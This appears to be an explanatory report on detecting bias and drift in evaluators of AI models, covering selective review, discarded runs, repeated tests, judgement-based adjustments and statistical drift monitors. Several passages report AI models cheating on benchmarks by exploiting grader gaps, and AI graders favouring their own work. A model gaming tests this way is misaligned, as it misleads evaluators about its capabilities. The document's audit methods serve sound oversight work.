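Grades often change between the first grading and publication. A grader who is unsure about a run can refer it to an adjudicator, and a developer can object to a grade. The evaluator may also declare a run invalid because a server crashed, repeat a test that gave an odd result, or rewrite a rule that turned out to be unclear. These steps correct real mistakes, and evaluators need them. But choosing which results get a second look can bias a score even if every later decision is right.

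If the evaluator keeps a log of these decisions, a monitor can calculate four signals from it.

| Signal | Calculation | Possible sign of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Referral rate by direction | Share of failures that go to the adjudicator, and share of passes | Results the developer dislikes get a second look more often |
| Reversal rate by direction | Share of referred failures that become passes, and share of referred passes that become failures | The gap between the two is larger for one developer than for others |
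| Exclusions by outcome | Share of failures declared invalid, and share of passes | Unwelcome results disappear more often |
| Repeats per result | Number of times the evaluator ran the test for each published score | Unwelcome results get more repeats |

The monitor can assess a rule change, which has no rate to compare, by scoring the same runs under the old and new rules and comparing how much each developer's score changes.

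### Reviewing only the failures

Suppose a model makes 200 runs on a capability benchmark, and 100 of them deserve a pass. The grader gets 10% of each group wrong, so 10 good runs fail and 10 bad ones pass. These mistakes cancel out, so the first score is 50%, which is correct. An adjudicator who never makes mistakes then reviews the 100 failures and passes the 10 good runs among them, which raises the score to 55%. Every reversal was correct, but the score is now five points too high because nobody reviewed the passes, which still include 10 bad runs.

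More generally, let *q* be the share of runs that deserve a pass, *a* the share of good runs that the grader fails, and *b* the false-pass rate. Then

$$\text{first score}=q(1-a)+(1-q)b$$

$$\text{score after reviewing all failures}=q+(1-q)b$$

The review removes the grader's errors against the developer but leaves all those in the developer's favour, so any remaining error favours the developer. The reviewed score can still be more accurate than the first. If 80% of the runs should pass, the first score is 74% and the reviewed score is 82%, so the error shrinks from six points to two.

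The referral rates would reveal the problem, because the adjudicator saw all of the failures and none of the passes. Someone who checked only the reversals would miss it, since each one holds up when inspected.

An appeals procedure tends to create this pattern without anyone intending it, because a developer has no reason to object to a pass on a capability benchmark. If the developer can tell which 10 of its failures were mistakes, it can appeal only those, win every appeal and still end up with a score of 55%. On a dangerous-capability test, it would appeal the mistaken passes instead, and the score would fall to 45%.

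Reviewing a random sample of both failures and passes removes the effect. If the adjudicator checks a random half of each, they will find about five mistakes among the failures and five among the passes, and the score will stay at about 50%. For the stronger model, the same review would raise the score from 74% to about 77%, halfway to its true score. Chance has more influence when the sample is smaller. With 20 failures and 20 passes, the score would typically move up or down by about 0.9 points.

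If a developer has already appealed its failures, the evaluator can still check a random sample of the passes. Finding 2 mistakes among 20 passes would suggest about 10 among all 100, and subtracting those would bring the score back to 50%. The corrected score is only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about three points.

An evaluator can refer failures for review more often than passes without being biased for or against a developer. A program that checks answers may fail a correct one over a misplaced comma but rarely pass a wrong one, so it makes sense to review more failures. Suppose an evaluator refers 30 of developer A's 100 failures and 10 of its 100 passes. Chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in 1,000. But if developer B's figures are 28 and 12, the evaluator is probably treating both developers alike.

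### Local and central readings in cancer trials

Cancer researchers have long compared first and second readings of scans. Many trials measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows or the patient dies. A doctor at the hospital usually judges from scans whether the tumour has grown, and often knows which treatment the patient is receiving. Many trials therefore add a blinded independent central review, in which outside radiologists read the same scans without knowing the treatment. When two central readers disagree, a third decides, and trials track the share of patients for whom this happens (Beaumont and Iannessi, 2023).

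*Blinded Independent Central Review of PFS Endpoint* (Amit, Bushnell and colleagues, 2009) describes two ways in which a hospital doctor might favour a new drug, both of which make it look better than it is. If a patient on the older treatment seems unwell, the doctor may declare tumour growth before the scans show it. If a patient on the new drug seems to be doing well, the doctor may overlook growth that meets the trial's definition and continue the treatment.

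A working group from the drug industry proposed checking whether local and central readers disagree differently in the two treatment groups. Two rates capture this. In each group, let *P* be the number of patients whose tumours grew according to the hospital doctor. Let *E* be the number for whom the doctor reported growth earlier than the central reader did, including cases where the central reader saw none. Let *L* be the number for whom the doctor reported it later or missed it. Then

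$$\text{early rate}=\frac{E}{P},\qquad \text{late rate}=\frac{L}{E+L}$$

Suppose doctors report growth in 100 patients on the older treatment, with 30 early calls and 15 late ones, and in 80 patients on the new drug, with 16 early calls and 24 late ones. The early rate, which is early calls as a share of patients with reported growth, is 30% for the older treatment and 20% for the new drug. The late rate, which is late calls as a share of all early and late calls, is 33% for the older treatment and 60% for the new drug. Both differences favour the drug, and the difference in late rates is about two and a half times its standard error.

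The total amount of disagreement between local and central assessments is much less informative than whether that disagreement differs between treatment groups. Amit and colleagues reported preliminary evidence that the total had no relation to how reliably a trial estimated the drug's benefit. When disagreement differed between the groups, however, local and central estimates of the benefit tended to diverge.

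The ovarian cancer trial ICON6 illustrates the distinction. According to *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial*, central reviewers removed eight cases of tumour growth and added one in one treatment group, and removed 13 and added two in the other. The hospital doctors clearly reported growth more readily than the central reviewers, which the score model would treat as a difference in severity. But the removals affected 7% of one group and 8% of the other, so the doctors showed little sign of favouring either treatment.

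Statisticians at the US National Cancer Institute, working with others, developed a different audit. It checks whether the trial's conclusion survives a blind second reading of some of the patients. The usual measure of benefit is the hazard ratio, which is the rate of tumour growth or death on the new drug divided by the rate on the older treatment. A ratio of 0.5 means that the drug halves the rate. If the hospital readings show a large and statistically significant benefit, central readers review a random sample, and the auditors estimate what a full central review would have found. A standard estimator for this kind of sample is

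$$\hat\theta=\hat\theta_C^{\,s}+\gamma\left(\hat\theta_L-\hat\theta_L^{\,s}\right)$$

Here each θ is a log hazard ratio, *C* stands for central readings, *L* for local ones, and *s* marks an estimate from the sample alone. The second term uses all patients' local readings to correct for a sample that is unusual by chance, and γ depends on how strongly the two kinds of reading are correlated. The drug passes the audit if its estimated benefit is still statistically significant and large enough to matter to patients.

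The institute's team applied this approach to a breast cancer trial in which the drug had a large effect. Amit and colleagues report that reviewing 20% of the patients would have confirmed the benefit 88% of the time. Confirming a moderate effect takes a larger sample, and even a full review may fail to confirm a small one, because the central readers also make errors.

Hospital doctors were less biased than many people had feared. Dodd, in *Use of blinded independent central review of PFS in definitive trials*, reported that local and central readings typically disagree about more than 30% of patients. Even so, the hazard ratios from the two readings had a correlation of 0.95 across one set of 27 trials and 0.91 across another 33. High correlation doesn't rule out a small constant bias, and a later study, *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, found signs that local doctors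 slightly overestimated the benefit of treatment. A review of 12 melanoma trials, *Survival Assessment by Central Review vs. Local Investigator in Metastatic Melanoma*, found strong agreement between the two readings, with small differences that rarely changed a trial's conclusions. It concluded that local readings are reliable enough to serve as the main measure in most trials of skin melanoma.

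Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials*, found that local and central readings agreed 87% of the time on whether a result was significant. They conflicted in six cases, and in five of those only the local reading was significant. If neither reading were biased, at least five of six conflicts would favour the local reading about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence of bias. Most of these researchers worked for Roche, and drug companies would save money if regulators stopped asking for central reviews.

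Neither audit is foolproof. Dodd mentions a comparison of the two methods in 26 trials. In one of them, a trial of carcinoid tumours, the difference in disagreement rates consistently missed a bias. Central review can also lack the scans it needs, because the patient usually leaves the study and scanning stops once a hospital doctor declares that a tumour has grown. If the central reader disagrees, nobody can tell when the tumour would have grown by the central reader's standard. An AI evaluator creates the same gap by stopping a run as soon as the first grader fails it.

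In 2012 a committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration unanimously supported considering audits of a sample. Its members wanted to keep full reviews, partly because the threat of a full review might discourage bias. They recommended neither method because they thought the methodology was not yet ready.

In AI assessments, developers take the place of the treatment groups. Suppose a blind second grader checks 100 random runs from each of two developers. The second grader overturns 12 passes and 3 failures for developer A, lowering its score by nine points, and 6 passes and 7 failures for developer B, raising its score by one. The second grader disagreed with the evaluator about equally often, 15 times for A and 13 for B, but relative to the second grader's results, the evaluator favoured A over B by 10 points. The standard error is about 5.2 points, so if the evaluator were fair,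 chance would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about one time in 18.

AI evaluators also lack a standard for how much disagreement is normal. *Setting the standard* (Goldmacher, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) gives oncologists one by pooling 39 trials, so that research teams can judge whether their disagreement rates are unusual.

### Runs declared invalid

An evaluator can change a model's score by discarding runs, even if no grade changes. If a model has 100 passes and 100 failures, and the evaluator discards 20 failures and 5 passes as invalid, the score rises from 50% to 54%. Discarding 10% of each would have left the score at 50%.

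Evaluators often have good reason to discard failed runs more frequently than passing ones, because a server crash usually makes a run fail. The monitor can check whether evaluators kept runs that had the same fault but passed. Ideally, the person who declares runs invalid sees the technical log but not the result.

Runs in which the model cheats are harder to score. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. If 100 runs include 50 honest passes, 40 failures and 10 passes by cheating, the score is 60% when cheating counts as success, 50% when it counts as failure, and 56% when the evaluator discards those runs.

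The choice mattered much more in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the method fits two numbers for each model, *h* and β. They imply that the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

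$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the time horizon and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For a strong model, which completes most short tasks, the estimate depends heavily on a small number of long ones.

Counting the cheating runs as failures, which is METR's standard rule, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, about 24 times the lowest estimate and well beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

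METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement of the model's abilities. A developer would want the lowest figure on a test for dangerous capabilities, so it matters that METR was following its standard rule. If METR had chosen the rule after seeing the results, a monitor would have had good reason to ask why.

METR concluded that the model had not reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, partly because of long-term trends in AI progress and partly because of other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR said this review did not change its conclusions.

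CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding cheating runs when they are rare. When they are common, it suggests that a grader could check every run and mark those with violations as failures. This distinction makes sense because the choice between discarding and failing runs hardly affects the results when only one run in 100 involves cheating. But the guidance doesn't define "rare" numerically, so evaluators should choose a threshold before they see the results. Hamin and Edelman, both of CAISI, reported in 2025 that models had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.1% to 0.3% of runs on two benchmarks and at least 4.8% on a third.

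Even a fair rule may remove more of one developer's runs than another's. On a benchmark of hacking challenges, CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had succeeded by cheating three times and its o3 once, while no other developer's models had done so. On the benchmark with the 4.8% rate, however, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had cheated successfully. CAISI had tested different models different numbers of times and warned against treating the counts as firm facts about any model. Unequal exclusions alone are therefore weak evidence of bias. Counting cheating as success would be unfair because, as CAISI's *Background* points out, it penalises models that keep to the intent of the task.

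A better test is whether the evaluator labels the same conduct the same way for every developer. A monitor could remove the developers' names from borderline transcripts and ask the adjudicators to judge them again. The monitor should also check how thoroughly the evaluator searched for problems. Searches for cheating mostly affect passes, while searches for crashed servers mostly affect failures, so an evaluator who does only one of them is mostly reviewing either passes or failures, not both.

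AI models increasingly take part in these decisions. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that under time pressure it had used the model extensively to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. Anthropic thought the risk was small because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals. But since some AI graders favour their own work, a monitor should record which model helped decide that a run was invalid.

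### Repeated tests

Repeating a test makes the score more precise if the evaluator sets the number of repeats in advance. When a model's true score equals the threshold, a fair test is equally likely to put it above or below. If the evaluator repeats the test only after an unwelcome result and reports the latest score, the chance of a welcome result rises from 50% to 75%. A second optional repeat raises it to 87.5%.

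Averaging the repeat with the first result reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. If the true score is 50% and each test uses 300 new questions, reporting only the repeat after an unwelcome result shifts the expected score by about 1.2 points. Averaging the two still shifts it by about 0.6 points, because welcome results are not retested and so have no second score that might lower them.

The Claude Opus 4.6 system card shows that unequal numbers of repeats can be harmless. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Anthropic ran its own model 1,335 times and reported 890 runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and 445 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Since Anthropic published averages, the extra runs made its own score more precise but not higher. Its comparison table also used OpenAI's score of 64.7%, obtained with OpenAI's own agent software, rather than the 57.5% that GPT-5.2-Codex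 got with the software Anthropic used for its own model. Anthropic's model scored 65.4%.

Anthropic could also have chosen a higher score for itself on another benchmark, MCP-Atlas. The table lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 59.5%, its score at the maximum effort setting, but Anthropic disclosed in a footnote that the model scored 62.7% at a lower setting. Anthropic used maximum effort for its results throughout the table, and it did so here even though this placed Claude below OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored 60.6%.

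In its tests of whether the model could automate AI research, Anthropic ran 30 trials and usually reported the highest score. Reporting the highest score makes a model look more capable, which helps the developer on an ordinary benchmark but counts against it on a dangerous-capability test. A monitor therefore needs to know how many times the evaluator repeated a test and how it combined the results.

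### Changed rules and discretionary adjustments

Evaluators sometimes have to change a rule after seeing results. In March 2026, METR removed a penalty term that it had mistakenly included when fitting its time-horizon curves. CAISI rewrote the instructions for several benchmarks after finding that some rules were missing, ambiguous or too broad. Both evaluators stated their reasons. The monitor's task is to make sure that the evaluator applies such a change to every developer, including those whose scores it lowers, and publishes the old and new figures together.

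An evaluator can also keep a rule but override its result. The best evidence comes from credit ratings. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of loans and bonds that banks divide into slices. Investors in the top slice are paid first. A leading rating agency used a computer model to calculate how much of each bundle deserved AAA, the highest rating, but could then depart from the model's result.

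In a 2009 draft of the paper, Griffin and Tang reported that 84% of these adjustments made the AAA slice larger and that the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points. In the fifth of bundles where the computer model allowed the smallest AAA slices, the agency raised the average slice from the model's 42.6% of the bundle to 69.4%. In the fifth where the model allowed the largest, the adjustment was close to zero, and 85.3% of the bundle ended up rated AAA.

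Some of that contrast may be a statistical artefact. Even if final ratings depended only loosely on the computer model, bundles with low model scores would tend to get larger upward adjustments than those with high scores. But this would not explain why so many adjustments were upward.

Griffin and Tang found that neither the skill of a bundle's manager nor the presence of insurance, both of which the model left out, explained the agency's adjustments. Several other plausible factors didn't explain them either. Bundles with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agency's analysts had spotted strengths the model missed. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that Moody's and S&P often disagreed considerably about a bundle's risks but typically gave AAA ratings to slices of the same size. The paper interprets their adjustments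 as a response to competition for business.

A monitor of AI evaluators could keep the same kind of record, noting for each assessment the verdict that the written rule implies, the verdict the evaluator published, and which of the two the developer would prefer. If 20 independent adjustments to the rule's verdicts were equally likely to go either way, 15 or more would favour the developer only about one time in 50. Later evidence about the models could help show whether the adjustments were justified.

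Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on judgement. The company wanted to know whether the model could fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers, a threshold that would require further safeguards. The model exceeded the limits on most of the automated tests. Those limits were meant to rule the ability out, so exceeding them called for closer scrutiny but did not mean the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic decided that the tests were no longer informative and relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

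The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said it was likely or already possible. After these conversations, it reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

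Anthropic explained that several of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. For example, some doubted that the model could handle a week's work even with human help. It said that each of them had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. That is plausible, but the follow-up could only lower the number of people who thought the model had crossed the threshold. It would not have revealed whether any of the other 11 had misunderstood the question.

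METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) confirmed that Anthropic had contacted only staff whose answers implied higher risk. METR pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, though it had only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic could truthfully claim only 15 answers below the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

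METR called the follow-up a minor issue and was more concerned about the survey's design. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which covered any probability under 50%, and staff were told in the introduction that their answers would help decide whether the model needed a higher level of protection. Based on other evidence, including its own tests, METR still agreed that the risk was very low.

The follow-up may not have changed Anthropic's decision. The company had set no numerical limit, but said it would expect many positive answers across most of its departments if a model had crossed the threshold. Five out of 16 might not have been enough. Anthropic also prepared the kind of risk report that crossing the threshold would have required, so it had less to gain from a reassuring survey. Still, it could easily have contacted all 16 people, or everyone whose answers seemed inconsistent in either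 direction. Someone who called replacement unlikely but reported an enormous productivity gain would have been as puzzling as someone who called it likely but reported hardly any gain.

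## Detecting change in an evaluator over time

Comparing evaluators with each other, or first grades with second grades, shows how an evaluator treats developers at a single point in time. But bias can also develop gradually, as an evaluator comes to depend on a developer, or suddenly, when a company updates the model behind an AI grader.

A moving average of an evaluator's scores cannot reliably show whether the evaluator has changed. Suppose the average over the latest eight weeks rises from 61 in March to 66 in September. The models may have improved by five points, or the evaluator may have become five points more lenient. If the evaluator switches to harder questions and becomes more lenient at the same time, the effects may cancel and leave the average flat.

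Anchor items help show whether scores rose because the models improved or because the evaluator became more lenient. An anchor item is a fixed piece of work with a settled reference score, which the evaluator grades again at intervals. Since the work never changes, a lasting change in its grade must come from the evaluator. For example, if the evaluator scores 40 anchors an average of 2 points above their reference scores in March and 6 points above in September, it has become 4 points more lenient. If its scores on ordinary work rose 5 points over the same period, and the anchors resemble that work, better models explain only about 1 point of the rise. The reference scores don't have to be perfect to measure this change, because an error in them affects both months equally.

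### Version changes in AI graders

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and severity changed in all five pairs by more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient between versions 4 and 4.5, then 133 points stricter in version 4.6. A school that switched from version 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups would have seen scores fall by 133 points even though the essays were no worse. Sunkavalli reached all the models through one Amazon service, so changes in Amazon's software may have contributed.

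Grading 20 fixed essays with both versions would have had at least an 86% chance of revealing each of the four larger changes. The smallest change, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. But the monitor has to grade the essays with the old version before it becomes unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study because the provider had reclassified it as a legacy model.

An evaluator may change even when its version name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that appeared in all eight runs with a dated version of GPT-4o in May and in none of eight identical runs in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update. That explanation is plausible, but this is only one case, and nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the model.

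Newer versions of an evaluator aren't reliably stricter or better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found no robust gain in grading accuracy between successive releases of MiniMax's models. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared older and newer versions of three openly available models on the same machine-learning research proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score as one another, though it wrote a specific comment on each, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed between version 3.1 and version 3.2. The average scores showed only that version 3.2 was somewhat more lenient.

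A monitor should therefore check the spread and order of the anchor scores as well as their average. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 gradings. If the new version gives most anchors the same score, or barely separates good work from bad, the evaluator shouldn't use it. If it ranks the anchors differently, the evaluator should grade the real work again or keep the old version. Adjusting scores by the average shift makes sense only if the test finds neither problem. Zhang and Yang set the test's exact limits after seeing much of their data, so they need testing on other kinds of work.

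### Re-marking old exam answers

Exam programmes had this problem long before AI graders existed. When a question is reused in a later year, a rise in the average score could come from better pupils or more lenient markers. To tell these apart, trend scoring has current markers regrade earlier answers. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) gives its markers a pool of answers scored in a previous assessment. In 2020, for example, markers regraded answers that nine-year-olds had written for the 2012 assessment, according to the National Center for Education Statistics' *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*.

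NCES's *t statistics* describes the test for a change in strictness. A supervisor subtracts the old scores from the new ones and divides the average difference by its standard error. If the result falls outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5, the markers stop until a trainer and the supervisor have decided what to do, which usually means discussing answers or retraining. With many answers, this rule interrupts marking on about 15% of the questions that are being marked soundly. NAEP can tolerate so many false alarms because each one leads only to a discussion. A monitor about to accuse an evaluator of bias would need a wider range to reduce the risk of a false accusation.

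NCES also expects current markers to agree with the old scores about as often as the earlier markers agreed with one another. For questions with two or three points, the two rates should be within 8 percentage points of each other. This comparison can catch markers who have become erratic without becoming more lenient or strict on average.

Drift in human evaluators can be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises research from 2019 in which essay markers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. marks exams commercially, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

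The selection of old answers for re-marking can make standards seem to drift when they haven't. Suppose 80% of answers deserve a pass, and past and current markers all wrongly fail 10% of the answers that deserve to pass and wrongly pass 10% of those that deserve to fail. About 31% of the answers that originally failed deserved to pass, but only 3% of those that passed deserved to fail. If a monitor picks 50 original failures and 50 original passes, the current markers will pass about 17 of the failures and fail about 6 of the passes. The pass rate rises from 50% to 61%, although the markers' standards haven't changed. If the monitor keeps the original proportions, with 26 failures and 74 passes, about nine answers move each way and the pass rate stays at about 74%.

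Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, found in simulations that picking equal numbers of old answers from each score category greatly increased false alarms in the usual test for drift. They recommend grouping the answers by original score and comparing each group's new scores with second scores from the original year. Another solution is to draw the old answers at random, as Li and Brown (2013) did in *A Trend-Scoring Study for the TOEFL iBT Speaking and Writing Sections*. Donoghue and Sgammato note that the same issues arise when one automated scoring engine replaces another. A monitor who chose anchors by a single earlier grade would have this problem, but could avoid it by grading all the chosen anchors again at the start and measuring later changes from that second grading.

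Once a programme has measured a shift, it can adjust later scores by the difference in averages, as Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* explains. With AI graders, this adjustment may still leave many verdicts wrong. One of Sunkavalli's strictest graders wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600. An adjustment based on 100 anchors cut that share to 10% but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%.

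### The cumulative-sum chart

An evaluator may drift so slowly that no single week's results stand out. The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small departures from the expected value until the total is convincing evidence of a change. Factories use it to catch gradual shifts in production, which Auburn University's course notes give as its main purpose.

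For an evaluator, the monitor takes each week's average anchor gap, subtracts the normal gap, and divides by the standard error. The result, $z_t$, is positive when the evaluator was more lenient than usual. With the standard formula, which appears in *Formulas for Cumulative Sums*, the running total is

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+z_t-k),\qquad C_0=0$$

The monitor subtracts the allowance, *k*, each week so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of strict weeks can't offset later leniency. Suppose the allowance is 0.5 and the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 3.

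| Week | Leniency gap (standard errors) | Gap minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The alarm comes in week five, although no single week looks unusual. Even the largest gap, 1.5 standard errors, would occur by chance about one week in 15. A test on the average of all five weeks would also have found the shift, but only if the monitor had known in advance which five weeks to combine.

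A higher alarm level produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. At a level of 3, an evaluator who hasn't changed sets off a false alarm about every 118 weeks on average. Adding a second chart for growing strictness, which a monitor needs on dangerous-capability tests, shortens that to about 59 weeks. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average of 465 observations between false alarms when both charts use a level of 5. If the evaluator becomes more lenient by one standard error, raising the level from 3 to 5 increases the average time to detect the change from about six weeks to ten.

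These figures assume that the weeks are independent and that the monitor knows the normal gap and the standard error. If the monitor estimates the normal gap from a few early weeks, an error in that estimate adds to the total every week and can eventually look like drift.

### Testing after every new result

Ordinary significance tests don't account for repeated looks at the data. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the monitor runs it once, at a time fixed in advance. If the monitor repeats it every week on all the data so far, each repeat is another opportunity for random variation to cross the significance threshold. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five weeks and 32% after 50, and it keeps rising toward certainty.

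In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) considers a company that uses an AI grader to track the quality of its own AI product. When the scores fall, the company needs to know whether the product got worse or the grader changed. Li presents a method that limits the total chance of a false alarm no matter how often the company checks for a change.

The method starts with a set of anchors that people have scored, 200 of them in the main experiments. After every five ordinary items, the grader scores one anchor chosen at random. With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the monitor converts the gap between the grader and the human label to the same range:

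$$\tilde g=\frac{\text{grader's score}-\text{human score}+1}{2}$$

A perfect match gives a value of 0.5. The baseline, $\tilde q_0$, is the average value over all the anchors at the start, so a grader that has always been a little generous doesn't set off an alarm.

The monitor then plays an imaginary betting game. It starts with one unit of money and, before each anchor result, bets that the gap will be above the baseline. After *n* results it has

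$$W_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(\tilde g_i-\tilde q_0)\bigr)$$

The stake, $\lambda_i$, can depend only on earlier results and must be small enough that the money never drops below zero. With a stake of 1 and a baseline of 0.50, a gap of 0.56 multiplies the money by 1.06 and a gap of 0.44 multiplies it by 0.94. If the grader hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the monitor can't expect a profit from any strategy. If the grader has become more lenient, the money tends to grow. Eighty gaps of 0.56 in a row would multiply it by more than 100.

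The alarm level comes from a theorem that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. A player who starts a fair game with one unit has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100. Li's monitor runs ten of these games at once, one betting on leniency and one on strictness for each of five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. It raises an alarm when any game reaches 100. An unchanged grader therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever setting off an alarm, even if the monitor is checked after every result.

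A second betting process monitors the product's scores for a fall. If only one alarm goes off, Li's rule attributes the change to the grader if it was the anchor alarm and to the product if it was the product alarm. If both go off, the rule attributes the change to the grader when the anchor alarm came first or followed the product alarm within a set number of items, called the guard window. If the anchor alarm came later, the rule attributes the change to the product. The rule favors the grader as the explanation because a changed grader makes the product alarm unreliable. A worse product can't affect the anchor scores, but a stricter grader can set off both alarms, so the anchor alarm has to go off before the guard window ends for the rule to identify the grader.

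### What the Who Drifted experiments found

Li tested the method by replaying real scores from Google's Gemini models in simulated streams of 1,200 items, with a change after item 300 in some of them. One change was a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most qualities. The other was a stricter prompt that told the same grader to reserve the top mark for flawless work and choose the lower mark when unsure. The table compares three methods on the same anchor results, and each figure is based on 60 runs. An alarm counts as a detection only if it came after the change.

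| Method | False alarms when nothing changed | New version detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting process | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Repeated z-tests | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley test | 8% | 8% | 65% |

The repeated z-tests used a moving window of recent results at the 5% level, which Li describes as standard industry practice. They raised alarms on three-quarters of the unchanged streams, which undermines their fairly good detection rate. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the cumulative-sum chart, controlled false alarms but detected the new version no more often than it raised false alarms.

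In Li's main result, the method identified the version change in all 60 runs. The table gives 97% because two of those alarms apparently came before the change. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the method identified the same change in 50 of 60 runs. It never attributed the change to the product, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the product alarm responds only to falling scores, and a more lenient grader raises them.

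The stricter prompt was a harder test of the blame rule because it lowered the product's scores. With a guard window of 300 items, the method correctly blamed the grader in 110 of 120 runs. In half of those runs the product had also become worse, and Li counts "grader" as the correct answer there by design. A company following the rule would have to fix or replace the grader before it could discover the problem with its product. With a guard window of 50 items, the method blamed the product in 29 of the 120 runs, up from 10 with the longer window. On the summaries, where the stricter prompt had a larger effect, the method with the longer window blamed the grader every time.

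These results depend on having enough anchors. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 items, the method detected the version change in only 4 of 60 runs. When Li artificially made the grader much stricter, the method reacted too slowly with this smaller set and attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. Even with the larger set, it took a median of 498 items, or about 100 anchor gradings, to detect the new version.

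The guarantee also requires an exact baseline. In Li's simulation, an unchanged grader returns the same stored score every time it grades an anchor. A live AI grader's scores often vary between attempts, so its baseline contains some error, which will eventually cause a false alarm if the monitor runs for long enough. Grading every anchor several times at the start would reduce the problem.

An evaluator of AI systems usually works on one assessment at a time. If it uses an AI grader, it can grade all 200 anchors before and after each assessment and compare the averages. The betting process is more useful when grading continues for months, or when the graders are people who can grade only a few anchors a week.

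### Drift toward one developer

Li's method detects that an evaluator has changed, but doesn't show whether the change favours a particular developer. It pools all the anchors, so a rise in one developer's scores can cancel out a fall in another's. Suppose half the anchors come from developer A's models and half from B's, and the evaluator initially scores both halves 2 points above their reference scores. Six months later, it scores A's anchors 6 points too high and B's 2 points too low. The average gap is still 2 points, so a test of the average doesn't detect the change, although the evaluator now favours A over B by 8 points.

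To find this, a monitor would need anchors from several developers and a test on the difference between their gaps. Li did not test this extension, which is reasoning from the method. The monitor would draw one anchor from each developer at a time and calculate

$$\tilde d=\frac{\tilde g_A-\tilde g_B+1}{2}$$

This figure also runs from 0 to 1, so the monitor can bet on it against its starting average, with the same limit on false alarms. General severity cancels out, as it does in the comparison of evaluator X with the panel. Four developers make six pairs, and each pair can be bet on in two directions, which gives 12 bets. Keeping the total false-alarm risk at 10% for a single overall score therefore requires an alarm level of 120. A monitor who watches many evaluators has to divide that risk further.

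The test needs more anchors because both gaps contain noise. Detecting a drift of a given size as reliably as with a single pool takes twice as many anchors per developer, or four times as many in total for two developers. Sunkavalli's smallest shift, which took about 100 essays to detect, would take about 400 if it affected only one of two developers.

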